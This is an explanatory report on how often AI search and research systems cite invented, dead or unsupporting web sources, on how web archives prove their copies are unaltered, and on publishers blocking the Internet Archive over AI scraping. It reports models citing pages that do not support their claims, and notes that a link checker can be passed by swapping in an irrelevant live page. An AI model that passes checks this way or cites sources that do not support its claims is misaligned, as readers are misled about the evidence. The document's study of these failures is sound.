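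They applied this to about 23,000 addresses that ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic gave when answering 100 research questions in Chinese and English. (The paper's larger total of 53,090 seems to include systems left out of the analysis.) Between 5.4% and 18.5% of each system's addresses did not resolve, and between 3.0% and 13.3% counted as invented. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest share of invented addresses and the deep research version of Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest. That version of Gemini also gave the most addresses, about 113 per question.

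Rao and colleagues conclude that deep research agents invent a larger share of their links than ordinary chatbots with search, at 10.7% compared with 4.8%. But they tested only two agents, and nearly three quarters of the agents' links came from Gemini. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5% of its links, a lower rate than six of the eight ordinary systems, so the difference may be due more to Gemini than to deep research.

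They also put 2,177 questions from experts in 32 fields to Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. Of the 168,021 web addresses in the search records that accompany the answers, 8.2% did not resolve, ranging from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. Claude's rate in medicine was 17.4%. Some of the addresses may belong to pages that the model found but did not cite.

Seo and colleagues found a similar spread in unreachable citations, from 2.1% to 15.5% depending on the model. One model cited an excellent source, the US government's Fifth National Climate Assessment, but readers could not open the link because the government had shut down that address months earlier.

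### Are the rates of invention lower bounds?

Rao and colleagues describe their rates as conservative lower bounds, meaning that the true rates are probably higher, but this is doubtful for invented links. A real page that went offline before the Wayback Machine copied it fails both tests and is counted as invented. The researchers acknowledge in a footnote that such pages inflate the count.

Their main defence is that they did not count an address as non-resolving when the server refused automated visitors. They also rechecked 600 addresses of uncertain status in a full browser and found that 89% were live or behind a barrier. This suggests that they missed few dead pages, but it does not show how many "invented" pages once existed. They may still have undercounted non-resolving addresses, because 57% of the 600 led to a paywall or a block on automated visitors, and some sites may put up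 the same barrier for an address that never existed.

A little algebra shows how much the unarchived pages could matter. Let N be the percentage of addresses that do not resolve, A the percentage that do not resolve but have a capture, and a the fraction of vanished real pages that the Wayback Machine had copied. The vanished real pages then make up A/a, and the truly invented addresses make up

N − A/a

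while Rao and colleagues report N − A. The two are equal only if the archive had copied every vanished page (a = 1).

For OpenAI's deep research agent, N is 10.1 and A is 6.6, giving the reported 3.5%. If the archive had copied 80% of the vanished pages, the true rate would be about 1.9%, and at 65% it would be zero. For Gemini's agent, N is 18.5 and A is 5.2, so the rate falls only from 13.3% to 12.0% at 80% and to 10.5% at 65%. The highest rate is therefore fairly robust, while the lowest ones could consist largely of real pages that the archive missed. The archive's coverage varies between languages and sites, and this test will become less reliable for newer pages from publishers that block the Wayback Machine.

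Four of OpenAI's ordinary search models together produced roughly 110 broken addresses, and the archive had no capture of any of them. Rao and colleagues take this as a sign that the models wrote the addresses without retrieving the pages. They may be right, but the archive may also lack a capture of an address that ends in a stray character or tracking code, even if it has captured the plain address.

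### A tool that checks links before the reader does

Rao and colleagues turned their method into a free, 83-line program called urlhealth, which sorts web addresses into live, dead, probably invented and unknown. In a trial with 435 of the expert questions, three models could run the program while writing and replace links that failed. The researchers report that the share of links that did not resolve fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

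The breakdown of the final answers supports the claim of "under 1%" for only two of the three models. Dead and probably invented links together make up 2.4% for GPT-5.1, 0.7% for Gemini and 0.5% for Claude. The program also could not classify between 10% and 20% of the links. If those were dead as often as in the browser recheck, the real totals would be about 2% for Claude and Gemini and between 4% and 5% for GPT-5.1. The starting figures also leave out unclassified links, so the improvement is still substantial.

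How well link checking works also depends on the model acting on the results. In an early trial, the smaller GPT-5 nano kept proposing links that the program had just rejected, in one case for 14 rounds, and 7.5% of its final links still failed.

The program tests only whether a page exists. A model can pass by replacing a dead link with a live page that does not support the claim. Readers would notice a dead link, but they would probably miss this error. The trial did not measure how often such replacements happened. However, a librarian or journalist can run the program on any answer without the AI company's permission.

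### Deep research agents

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested for all three failures in reports by 14 models. They gave each model a web search tool and told it to write a report with citations. Another program then paired each sentence with its link, checked whether the link worked, and fetched the page. An AI judge decided whether the page was on the subject and whether it supported the facts in the sentence.

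For the 11 leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were relevant. GPT-5.4 had one failed link in 2,159. But the pages supported the facts they were cited for in only 39% (GPT-5 Mini) to 77% (Claude Opus 4.5) of cases. A reader who only opens the links would see working pages on the right subject and might reasonably assume they support the report.

The researchers work for PricewaterhouseCoopers, a consultancy whose clients may want to buy checks of this kind, though that gives it no obvious reason to favour one AI company. The scoring is a bigger concern. People reviewed 50 to 100 of the AI judge's decisions to calibrate it, but the paper does not report how often the reviewers agreed with the judge. It also describes 130 questions, but success rates such as 83.3% and 96.7% are possible with 30 questions per model but not with 130, so the scores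 probably rest on fewer reports than described.

How much of each page the judge read could matter even more. For the relevance test, Onweller and colleagues cut each page to 5,000 characters, about 800 words. They do not say whether they did the same for the fact check, in which a claim fails if the judge cannot find it on the page. A long government report usually names its subject in the first 800 words and gives most of its figures later. Cutting it there would leave the relevance score high and the factual score low, which is the pattern they found. The range of 39% to 77% may therefore be too low, and the paper does not give enough detail to correct it.

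They also varied how many times two models could use the search tool, from 2 to 150. With more searching, the rate at which cited sources supported the answers fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. They attribute this to models having too much material and confusing which page each fact came from.

The scoring rule could produce some of this drop. When a link comes at the end of a passage, the program applies it to every earlier sentence in the passage that has no link of its own. If more searching leads to longer passages, the program will match more sentences with links meant for other sentences. Seo and colleagues found a mild trend the other way, with misrepresentation falling from 34% in answers with up to five citations to 28% in those with more than twenty. More citations are not the same as more searching, but their finding is a reason to be cautious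 about the drop, which was measured in two models.

### Why the figures differ so much

*DeepTRACE*, an earlier audit by Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), builds two grids for each answer, with a row for every statement and a column for every source. The first grid marks which sources the answer cites for each statement, and the second marks which sources support it. A citation is accurate if it is marked in both grids. Between 40% and 80% of citations were accurate, depending on the system.

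Suppose an answer cites three pages for one claim and only one of them supports it. Xu and colleagues would score the answer at 100%, because they check whether any cited page supports the claim. Onweller and colleagues would score it at 33%, because they judge each citation separately. Both measures are reasonable. The first shows whether a reader who opens every link will find support, and the second shows how likely a reader who opens one at random is to find it.

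| Study | Systems | Questions | What counts as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Google AI Overviews | Trending US searches, half of them about sport | No cited page supports the claim, or cited pages conflict | 11% |
| Seo and colleagues | Ten models with web search | Stack Exchange questions that need expertise | The cited page lacks or contradicts what the sentence says | 12–45% |
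| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | Search chatbots and deep research agents | A set that includes debate questions | The cited page does not support the statement | 20–60% |
| Onweller and colleagues | Leading commercial models as research agents | Research questions that need several sources | The cited page does not support the sentence, or the judge is unsure | 23–61% |

The questions also differ in difficulty. The start time of a match is easy to copy from a page, while a research question may require the model to combine several pages, none of which states the conclusion. Google also chooses when to show an Overview, and says it does so when it has high confidence in the answer. The 11% therefore comes from fairly easy questions and doesn't show that Google's model cites better than the others.

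An unreliable judge can also raise the measured failure rate. If 10% of claims lack support and the judge is wrong about one in ten claims, both supported and unsupported, it will correctly fail 9% of all claims and wrongly fail another 9%. The measured rate will be 18%, almost double the true one. The DeepTRACE judge, GPT-5, had a correlation of only 0.62 with human verdicts on factual support.

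One DeepTRACE result looks especially doubtful for this reason. The paper reports that 97.5% of the statements from Perplexity's deep research agent had no support in any of the agent's listed sources. If at least 40% of that agent's citations were accurate, as the reported range implies, it must have left nearly all its statements uncited, which would be strange for a product built around citing sources.

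None of these studies tested a model released since the summer of 2026. The newest in the link study was GPT-5.1, and the newest in the study of research agents were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Later models may do better, but newer versions have not always had better citation support. In the tests by Onweller and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 54%, compared with 77% for Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored 48%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.2.

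## How can an archive prove that its copy has not been changed?

A web page that supports an AI answer today can later change or disappear. The Pew Research Center (2024), in *When Online Content Disappears*, tested a large sample of web pages and found that 38% of those that existed in 2013 were gone ten years later. Of the English Wikipedia articles it sampled, 54% had at least one dead link in their references. These figures understate the problem for someone checking a claim, because a page that still loads counts as available even if its text has changed. Rao and colleagues found that links in AI answers also stop working.

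Once a page is gone, an archived copy may be the only evidence left. A reader who relies on it has to trust that the archive saved what the site really served, and that nobody has altered the copy since. Cryptography can easily show whether the copy has been altered since it was saved. Readers still mostly have to trust that the archive saved the page accurately, although it helps if several archives saved it independently.

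### How a crawler makes a capture

Suppose a crawler asks the observatory's server for the sunset table for Portland, Maine. The server replies with a code showing whether it found the page, a few lines of technical information and the page itself. The page refers to other files, such as images and scripts, and the crawler requests each of them in the same way.

The crawler writes all this to a file in the WARC (Web ARChive) format, which became a standard in 2009, according to Archive-It's *The stack*. The IIPC, a consortium of national libraries and the Internet Archive, sets out the rules in *The WARC Format 1.0*. A WARC file is a series of records. One record can hold the crawler's request and another the server's complete reply. Every record must have an identifier, a type, a length, and the date and time the capture began, to the second. It can also include the server's IP address.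 If the crawler returns next month and finds the same table, it can write a short "revisit" record instead of storing the page again.

A large archive holds billions of records, so it keeps an index, often in a format called CDX, that lists where to find the record for each address and date. When a reader asks for the table as it stood on 3 October, the archive's software looks up the record closest to that date, fetches it and rebuilds the page in the reader's browser.

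A WARC file documents a capture in detail but proves little to someone who distrusts the archive. The capture date comes from the crawler's own clock, and the format makes hashes optional. Even when a record includes a hash, the hash is stored in the same file as the page, so anyone who can edit the page can also replace the hash.

### What a capture leaves out

An archive's crawler saves what the server sent it, which may differ from what a reader saw. Many weather sites guess a visitor's location and show the sunset time there. A crawler in California would save the California time, and a reader in Maine who opened the capture might think the site was wrong. A crawler without a subscription gets only the opening of a paywalled article. Some publishers block archive crawlers.

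Other pages arrive almost empty, and scripts load the content as the reader scrolls or presses a button. A crawler that does not run scripts saves only the nearly empty page. Newer tools capture pages through a browser, but they still miss anything that appears only after a click they did not make. For example, they can save the input form of an online sunset calculator, but not its answers for thousands of towns.

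A rebuilt page can also combine parts saved on different dates. If the archive saved the text of a report in October and its chart the following March, the reader may see both on one page under the October date. Anyone relying on the chart should check when the archive captured the image.

AI answers are harder to archive than pages. Cohen (2026) points out in *Scholarship Will Soon Be Much Harder to Save* that a language model gives a slightly different answer each time, even to the same input. A reader who wants to dispute an answer later has to save it when it appears, because asking again may not reproduce it.

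### From a hash to a signature

The hash function SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 32-byte code, or hash, usually written as 64 letters and digits. If the captured table gives sunset as 6.13 p.m. and somebody changes it to 6.43, the file's new hash will look nothing like the old one, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. The older function SHA-1, which appears in IIPC's examples, is weaker. In 2017 researchers produced two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash. Any hash helps only if the reader gets it from somewhere a forger could not also change.

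An archive could publish the hash of every file it holds, but the list would soon become unwieldy. A Merkle tree, named after the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, reduces it to a single hash. The archive puts the file hashes in pairs, joins the two hashes in each pair and hashes the result. It then pairs up the new hashes and repeats the process until only one is left, called the root. For four files with hashes a, b, c and d,

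root = H(H(a + b) + H(c + d))

where H is the hash function and + means writing one hash after another. To show that the third file belongs to the collection, the archive gives the reader that file, d and H(a + b). The reader hashes the file to get c, hashes c and d together, joins H(a + b) to the result in the right order and hashes once more. If the answer matches the published root, the file is unchanged.

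Doubling the number of files adds only one level to the tree. For 1,048,576 files (2 to the power 20), the proof needs 20 hashes, one for each level. At 32 bytes each, the hashes take 640 bytes, and the proof also includes the file's position in the list. The full list of hashes would take more than 33 million bytes.

A published root doesn't show when the archive built the tree. The archive could alter some files, build a new tree and claim that it was years old. To rule this out, the archive can send the root to an outside timestamping service, which adds the time from its own clock and signs the two together. The service receives only the hash, so it learns nothing about the files. A timestamp shows that a file existed by a certain moment, which is enough to expose a later forgery. It doesn't show when the file was made, because anyone can have an old file stamped today. Someone on GitHub,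 a site where programmers share code, suggested adding such timestamps to anonymously signed captures to show when somebody made the file, which slightly overstates what a timestamp can prove.

A digital signature shows who vouches for the copy. The archive keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. It uses the private key to compute a signature from the hash. Anyone can use the public key to check the signature, but not to make a new one.

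Kreymer, Cushman and Summers, in *WACZ Signing and Verification*, combine most of these tools for a format called WACZ, which packs WARC files and their index into one zip file:

1. The software hashes every file in the package and lists the hashes in a manifest.
2. It hashes the manifest, so that one hash covers everything.
3. The archive signs that hash with the same key as its website's security certificate, which ties the signature to a domain name.
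4. An outside service timestamps the signature.

The reader's software recomputes the hashes, checks the signature and the outside timestamp, and confirms that the stated creation time is within ten minutes of that timestamp. The manifest is a plain list rather than a Merkle tree, which is enough for a package of a few hundred files. Someone without a domain name can sign anonymously, but readers then need another way to find out who owns the key.

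### What the proofs do not cover

If every check passes, the reader knows that the copy has not changed since the date of the timestamp. The checks don't show that the page is true or that the archivist captured it faithfully. An archivist could edit the table before signing it, and every check would still pass.

A signature from the observatory itself would solve the second problem. The encrypted connection behind the padlock in a browser does not provide one. It lets the crawler confirm that it has reached the real site, but both sides then use the same secret keys, so the crawler could have written any message that the server could. A recording of the exchange therefore cannot prove to a third party what the server sent. Kreymer and colleagues say that existing web standards do not solve this, and that proposals for servers to sign what they send would require sites to support a new protocol.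 Sites that want to be able to disown an old page have little reason to adopt one.

Keys also become less safe with time. In *Preserving Peer Replicas By Rate-Limited Sampled Voting*, a 2003 design for library archives, Maniatis, Roussopoulos and colleagues reject long-term secret keys for material that must last for decades, because such keys tend to leak eventually and recovering from a leak is extremely difficult. A thief with the archive's key could sign a forged table. An outside timestamp would limit the damage, because a forgery made in 2026 could not carry a stamp from 2024 unless the timestamping service had been compromised too. Signatures seem adequate for checking an AI answer against a page from the past few years, but over several decades it is safer if other organisations hold the same copy.

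### How libraries compare their copies

LOCKSS ("Lots of Copies Keep Stuff Safe"), a programme at Stanford's libraries, is built on this idea. Each library runs its own computer, which collects journals with the publishers' permission and regularly compares its copies with those of other libraries. According to LOCKSS, its main network for journals and books has 80 libraries.

A related archive run by publishers and research libraries, CLOCKSS, has documented how the comparison works. For one volume of a journal, it goes like this:

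1. One library's computer picks a random sample of the others and sends each a new random number.
2. Each of those computers generates a random number of its own. For every file in the volume, it hashes the two numbers together with the file's contents and sends back the results.
3. The first computer does the same calculation on its own files and compares the hashes.
4. If one of its files is missing or differs from the consensus, it requests a copy from a library that agreed with the consensus, and checks that copy as well.

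The random numbers force every computer to read its files again. Without them, a library whose disk had failed could keep sending a hash it had computed years earlier. Around 2014, CLOCKSS had 12 computers. Each checked its copy of a volume roughly every 100 days, so the network checked one of the copies about every eight days.

LOCKSS does not use a central list of correct hashes. Its *Preservation Principles* argues that such a list gives an attacker a single target for the whole collection. The page promotes LOCKSS over other systems, but the argument is sound, because a person who changed the list could make every good copy look damaged.

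Maniatis and colleagues explain how voting among libraries reveals tampering. A failing disk usually damages one library's copy, which then loses the vote overwhelmingly, and the software repairs it. Someone who wants to rewrite an article everywhere has to change it at many libraries, and until they have reached nearly all of them, some votes will be close. If four of ten voters hold the altered version, the software should raise an alarm without repairing anything, and a person has to work out which version is right.

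Comparing copies also helps guard against a dishonest archivist. If ten libraries downloaded an article separately and all have the same text, it is unlikely that one of them made it up. Maniatis and colleagues consider such agreement the best available guarantee of authenticity when publishers do not sign their work. Comparison suits journal articles, because every library should receive the same file, but it would not work for a page whose content differs by visitor, such as one that shows local sunset times.

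LOCKSS is less useful to a member of the public who doubts an AI answer. According to the programme's page on how LOCKSS works, its networks so far either give readers no direct access or serve a copy only when the original is unavailable. In the 2003 design, a library's computer passes on the publisher's version whenever it can get one. If the publisher had quietly changed a figure in an article, the reader would get the new figure, even though the old one was still on the library's disk.

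### Why independence matters more than the number of copies

Suppose three libraries each hold a copy of a dataset, and each has a 5% chance of losing its copy over some period. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing all three is

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125, or 0.0125%.

Now add a 2% chance of one event that destroys all three copies at once. The total becomes

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.000125 ≈ 0.0201, or about 2%.

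That is about 160 times the earlier risk, and adding more copies with the same weakness cannot bring it below 2%. Two copies with no shared weakness would have a 0.25% chance of both being lost, making them about eight times safer than any number of copies exposed to the shared event. The 5% and 2% are assumptions, but whatever the true figures, the total risk cannot be lower than the risk that all the copies share.

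Keeping copies in different cities doesn't protect them if someone with a single password can delete them all. LOCKSS warns about copies that depend on the same software, hardware, organisation or staff, and a court order could remove every copy held in one country. Maniatis and colleagues assume that libraries use several independently written versions of the software, because an attacker who finds a flaw in one version could quickly take over every computer that runs it.

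### The October 2024 attack on the Internet Archive

On 9 October 2024, attackers defaced the scripts on the Internet Archive's website, exposed users' email addresses and encrypted passwords, and flooded the site with traffic. KQED reported the theft in *Hackers Steal Information From 31 Million Internet Archive Users*. The archive took its site offline to secure it and said its stored data were safe.

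According to Kahle's *Learning from Cyberattacks* (2024) and the Internet Archive's other updates, the archive restored the Wayback Machine on 13 October, its archiving service for libraries on 17 October, and the rest of the main site, in read-only form, on 21 October. Users could not save pages to the Wayback Machine until 4 November, according to Engadget's *The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine is fully back in action* (2024). Readers therefore lost access to old captures for about four days, and for nearly four weeks they had to find another way to preserve pages that might soon change.

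According to the archive, the attack interrupted access without damaging the collection, but outsiders had little means of confirming that. Someone who had kept signed copies of particular captures from before 9 October could have compared them with the archive's versions, but everyone else had to take the archive's word. The defaced scripts were a further danger because scripts control what appears in a visitor's browser, so an attacker who controls them could display a false page while the stored file stayed intact. Readers who downloaded the file and checked its signature with their own software would not be fooled.

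Earlier that year, another flood of traffic had repeatedly knocked the archive offline over three days. Kahle, its founder, wrote that the archive had always concentrated on building and preserving collections, and that the attacks were a reminder of how much people depend on reliable access. The archive strengthened its firewalls and added staff. These changes should make failures rarer, but most readers still reach old web pages through one organisation's website.

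### Copying US federal data in 2025

In early 2025, after a change of administration, US federal agencies took some web pages and datasets offline. Harvard Law School Library's Library Innovation Lab had already begun copying the files listed on data.gov, the government's catalogue of public data. The lab's *Announcing Data.gov Archive* (2025) puts the collection at 16 terabytes and more than 311,000 datasets when it launched on 6 February. The collection has since reached 17.9 terabytes and 311,604 datasets, according to the lab's *Data.gov Archive Search*.

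If an AI answer quotes the price of carrots from a federal dataset on fruit and vegetables and the agency's page is gone, a reader can download Harvard's copy as one zip file. The file uses the BagIt format, which, according to Dublin Core, was created in 2007 because the California Digital Library had to send several terabytes of web archives to the Library of Congress. Harvard's Library Innovation Lab says each package contains the data files, a record of the requests and replies that fetched them, a list of SHA-256 hashes and a set of signatures. The Lab numbers its downloads of each dataset so readers can tell earlier versions from later ones.

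Hardy, in *Replication of Government Datasets and the Principles of Provenance*, compares the signature to a wax seal on an envelope. The signature shows that the data have not changed since the Lab copied them, whoever the reader gets them from. It cannot reveal changes that an agency made beforehand, so the download date of each dataset matters. The Lab collected the first copies between 19 November 2024 and 6 February 2025. The administration changed on 20 January, so some copies predate the change and others may not. The Lab announced daily updates from 6 February.

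The archive is also less complete than the announcements suggest. Cushman writes in *The Data.gov Archive at the Harvard Law School Library Innovation Lab* that it contains every dataset on data.gov, but the Lab's program collected only files that the catalogue linked to directly, according to its technical notes. When the catalogue linked to a web page that led to the data, somebody still had to collect the data separately.

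Cushman, who directs the Lab, compares the project to the library's 39 early manuscripts of Magna Carta. Those manuscripts are separate copies, but the data.gov archive is one collection made by one institution, and the Lab's download instructions lead to Amazon's cloud storage. Hardy notes that government records on paper were nearly impossible to forge because so many legitimate copies existed. Signatures make it easier to have many legitimate copies again, because a university abroad can host the files and its readers can confirm that they match Harvard's without trusting the new host.

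Library Innovation Lab (2025) reports that the Data Rescue Project had also saved more than 1,000 federal datasets by October 2025, most of them held at the University of Michigan. The Lab had copied 710 terabytes of Smithsonian collections data, about 40 times the size of its data.gov archive. To keep access costs down, it built a search page for the data.gov archive that runs in the reader's browser and needs no dedicated search server.

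### Offline copies of Wikipedia

Wikipedia is small enough for readers to keep at home. The Wikimedia Foundation regularly publishes files containing the text of every article, with hashes for checking the download. Kiwix, a free program from a Swiss non-profit, offers Wikipedia as a single file that people can read offline. The English edition with pictures is roughly 100 gigabytes, which fits on a memory card, and versions without pictures are much smaller.

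Thousands of copies on private disks in different countries are exposed to few of the risks that could take a website offline. But if one edition contains an error or a piece of vandalism, every copy of that edition has it. The copies also go out of date, and the download includes Wikipedia's articles but not the pages they cite. A reader who wants to check an article about a treaty against the treaty itself needs the internet or a library.

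ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, so a copy of Wikipedia from before that date cannot contain a claim that somebody took from ChatGPT. If a reader suspects that an editor took the date in the current article on the treaty from a chatbot, the reader can check whether the 2022 copy already had it.

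## Why are publishers blocking web archives, and what could be agreed instead?

An archive can confirm what was on a web page only if it copied the page. Since 2025, hundreds of news sites have told the Internet Archive to stop copying their pages, because they fear that AI companies will take articles from the Wayback Machine instead of paying for them. The fear has some basis, though no news publisher has publicly shown that this has happened to its articles. Some compromises would keep a record for readers without giving AI companies a free copy, but each would deny readers, publishers or archives something they want.

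### How the blocks spread

Reddit blocked the Archive in August 2025, so the Wayback Machine could save Reddit's home page but not individual discussions. Reddit sells AI companies access to those discussions and, according to Techdirt's *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive*, did not want companies to get around those deals by using the Wayback Machine.

The New York Times followed late in 2025 by setting its servers to refuse the Archive's crawlers, which it calls "hard blocking". At the end of the year it also listed one of the crawlers in its robots.txt file, where a site asks crawlers to stay away. The Guardian still lets the crawler in, according to WIRED's *The Internet's Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in Peril* (2026), but the Wayback Machine's interface and the Archive's API, through which programs request data, filter out its articles. Its home pages and topic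 pages stay visible, so a reader can see that the Guardian ran a story on a certain day but cannot easily read the story as it appeared then.

In January 2026 Nieman Lab, a Harvard publication about journalism, searched a list of 1,167 news sites and found that 241, in nine countries, disallowed at least one of four crawlers linked to the Internet Archive. Techdirt quotes Nieman Lab's reporters as saying that 87% of the 241 belonged to USA Today Co., the largest newspaper company in the United States. A later article, *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive's access* (Deck and Tameez, 2026), put the company's share at about 80%.

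The higher figure fits the other numbers better. USA Today Co. papers made up 18% of the list, or about 210 sites, and 210 is 87% of 241. If the higher figure is right, nearly every one of the company's papers on the list had the block, which suggests a single decision at head office. Only about 31 (3%) of the roughly 957 other sites had it.

By May 2026 the count had risen to 382 sites in ten countries, 342 of them local outlets. Many belong to five chains, two of them owned by the hedge fund Alden Global Capital. Deck and Tameez had added crawler names to their search and checked sites outside the original list, so the rise of 141 sites does not reliably show how fast the blocks spread. They also counted bans on a crawler name that the Wayback Machine does not use, according to its director, Mark Graham. They kept that name because publishers who ban it believe they are banning the Archive.

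Originality AI, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, found 23 major news sites blocking "ia_archiverbot", another name that Graham says the Wayback Machine does not use. *News outlets like NYT and USA Today are blocking the Internet Archive* (Lozo, 2026) describes these 23 as part of the 241, but the two counts measured different things.

### A request addressed to names

The robots.txt file sits at a fixed address on a website. These lines ask two crawlers to stay away from the whole site:

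```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: archive.org_bot
Disallow: /
```

GPTBot collects training text for OpenAI, and archive.org_bot is the Internet Archive's crawler. A robots.txt file cannot stop either of them. The technical standard for robots.txt, published in 2022, states that its rules do not control access, and a crawler can ignore them or give a false name. With a hard block, the server refuses to send the page, but this works only on crawlers that the server recognises.

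The file names crawlers but cannot express what a site owner lets them do with the text. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn has therefore added a comment to its file saying that it refuses AI training but allows search and answers, according to Lahore Times' *One Cloudflare Switch Hides 2.5m Websites From ChatGPT and Baidu* (2026). Crawlers skip comments, so only people will read this one.

When an AI company uses separate crawlers for training and citation, some publishers block the first but allow the second. ECO's *Proibido treinar, permitido citar. A estratégia de 70 publishers face à IA* (2026) reports an analysis of 70 large publishers by FT Strategies, a consultancy. Of these, 39 blocked GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, but only 16 blocked the OpenAI crawler that lets ChatGPT cite their pages. The most widely blocked crawler, at 48 publishers, belongs to Common Crawl, a non-profit that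 copies much of the web and gives the copies away in bulk. The Wayback Machine shows people one page at a time, so publishers have less reason to block it.

Some site owners may block more than they intend. In a November 2026 study of 71 million websites by the research firm Piperic, reported by Lahore Times, 3.5 million sites disallowed GPTBot. On 71% of those, the list of banned crawlers exactly matched one that the internet company Cloudflare adds when an owner turns on a single setting. That list also includes the crawlers that the Chinese search engines Baidu and Petal Search use to build their indexes.

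A newspaper's rules for crawlers also don't cover archived copies of its pages, because neither the Archive nor the AI crawlers apply them there, as Pixel Envy's *Publishers Are Restricting Internet Archive, Access Attempting to Avoid A.I. Scraping* points out. A newspaper can ban GPTBot from its own site but has no say over whether GPTBot reads the same article in the Wayback Machine.

The Internet Archive has not always followed robots.txt. In 2017 it said that rules written for search engines suited archives badly and that it planned to rely on them less, though it still removes material when owners ask. A publisher's robots.txt block therefore doesn't prove that the Internet Archive has stopped capturing its site. Archive.today, whose operator is anonymous, ignores robots.txt and bypasses paywalls. On a podcast published by the Internet Archive, the technology lawyer Kendra Albert recalled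 allegations that Archive.today had used its visitors' browsers to flood a critic's website with traffic. If publishers block the Internet Archive, readers may have to rely on copies from archives like Archive.today.

### What publishers are protecting

Publishers sell the same articles in several ways, and a free copy could undercut all of them. Subscribers have less reason to pay if they can read the articles in the Wayback Machine. The Financial Times blocks all bots from its paywalled articles, so the Wayback Machine usually has only the free ones.

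Publishers now also sell their text to AI companies. Press Gazette's *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR* reports that Amazon's 2025 licence with the Times lets it show excerpts and train models. TheWrap's *AI Is Paying for News, but at What Price?* quotes Google as saying that more than 400 publications take part in its programme of paid rights for AI products. A company that can get the text elsewhere, such as from a web archive, will presumably offer less. Mike Masnick, who founded Techdirt, sees the blocks mainly as a negotiating tactic.

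Lawsuits add to the pressure on publishers to block archives. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, and USA Today and several sister papers did so in October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *NYT, Economist among publishers joining coalition to curb unpaid AI use*. Albert suggests that lawyers may find it simpler to block every bot than to explain in court why a publisher allowed some and blocked others.

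Nicholas Thompson, who runs The Atlantic, calls the Wayback Machine "an amazing resource" but blocks it. According to the Internet Archive, he worries about smaller AI developers as well as the large companies. That concern is reasonable because a small developer may have no licence and no reputation to protect.

### The case for letting archives in

In Techdirt's *Preserving The Web Is Not The Problem. Losing It Is* (2026), Graham calls the publishers' concerns "understandable, but unfounded". He says the Wayback Machine is for human readers and that the Archive filters and limits automated requests. The Archive does not generally give out the files behind its captures. At the Times's request, it also switched off a feature that listed large numbers of the newspaper's archived addresses, which a scraper could have used to find pages to copy.

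The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argues that publishers should fight AI companies in court and leave libraries out of the dispute. It says archiving is lawful for the same reasons as search engines, which also have to copy pages. Albert agrees that archives have strong arguments under copyright law, but warns that no Supreme Court case deals with web archiving and that the law on automated copying is less settled, since the reason for copying makes little difference under it. EFF is probably right in principle but somewhat too confident that courts would agree.

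Wikipedia alone links to more than 2.6 million archived news articles, according to Archive staff cited by EFF. If publishers keep new articles out of the Archive, editors will have fewer archived copies to link to, and a reader who follows a dead link in a few years may find no saved copy.

A publisher's own site is not a safe substitute for an independent archive, as two events in the autumn of 2026 show. In October, old articles disappeared from the feminist site Jezebel, including investigations into rape cases, and some later came back without their authors' names. *Who Owns a Newsroom's Memory?* (HR NEWS, 2026) relays estimates of how many articles disappeared from Jezebel and a sister site, from just over 100 to at least 1,000. The owner disputes parts of the account. In November, Salon announced that it was closing after 31 years. The Wayback Machine has more than 250,000 of its articles,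 according to the Internet Archive's *Preserving 30 Years of Salon Journalism* (2026).

The Internet Archive was incomplete even before publishers began blocking it. It reports that its data scientist Sawood Alam looked at the vanished pages in the Pew Research Center's study of dead links and found that the Wayback Machine had saved roughly 15% of them.

### Have AI companies taken news text from the Wayback Machine?

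The Guardian has no documented case of anyone taking its pages from the Internet Archive. It acted after finding frequent visits from the Archive's crawler in its logs, but those visits show only that the Archive was copying the pages. Robert Hahn, who handles the Guardian's licensing, considers the Archive's API the obvious target and the Wayback Machine "less risky" because its data are less neatly organised.

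Times spokesperson Graham James says AI companies are violating copyright law by using Times content on the Archive, according to The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive’s Wayback Machine*. But Deck and Tameez wrote in May 2026 that no news publisher had confirmed to them that an AI company had scraped its content from the Wayback Machine. Reddit said in August 2025 that it knew of AI companies scraping its discussions from the Wayback Machine, but it did not name them or publish its evidence.

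The evidence that text from the Archive has reached AI training data is firmer. The Next Web mentions a 2023 Washington Post analysis that found some in major training sets. The Post had examined C4, a Google collection drawn from pages that Common Crawl copied in 2019. OpenAI did not announce GPTBot, or a way to refuse it, until 2023, so copying those pages did not evade a ban on AI crawlers. The finding also doesn't show how much of the text was news.

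The best support for the publishers may come from the Internet Archive itself. *An Update on Wayback Machine Access*, which it posted in September 2026, describes waves of high-volume automated traffic to the Wayback Machine. The post does not identify the senders or what they wanted, but someone is plainly trying to download a lot of pages.

Publishers are unlikely to have proof even if AI companies are taking their articles from the Archive, because requests for captures go to the Archive's servers and don't appear in the newspaper's logs. Their lack of proof is therefore weak evidence that it isn't happening. The Archive could help by letting an outside auditor examine its traffic to news captures and publish totals without identifying readers. SPUR, a coalition of more than 80 publishers and associations, released a standard in October 2026 for AI companies to report how they use media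 content. If those reports included the address that supplied each text, they would show which texts came from an archive. But a company that takes text secretly is unlikely to report it.

Blocking the Wayback Machine may not protect publishers much, even if some scrapers do use it, because scrapers also take content directly from publishers' sites. Reach, a British newspaper group, counted more than 100 million successful scrapes of its content in six months, according to Digiday's *The transatlantic push to rein in stealth bots is gathering pace*. As publishers get better at stopping direct scraping, though, archived copies will become more attractive to scrapers.

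### What each compromise would cost

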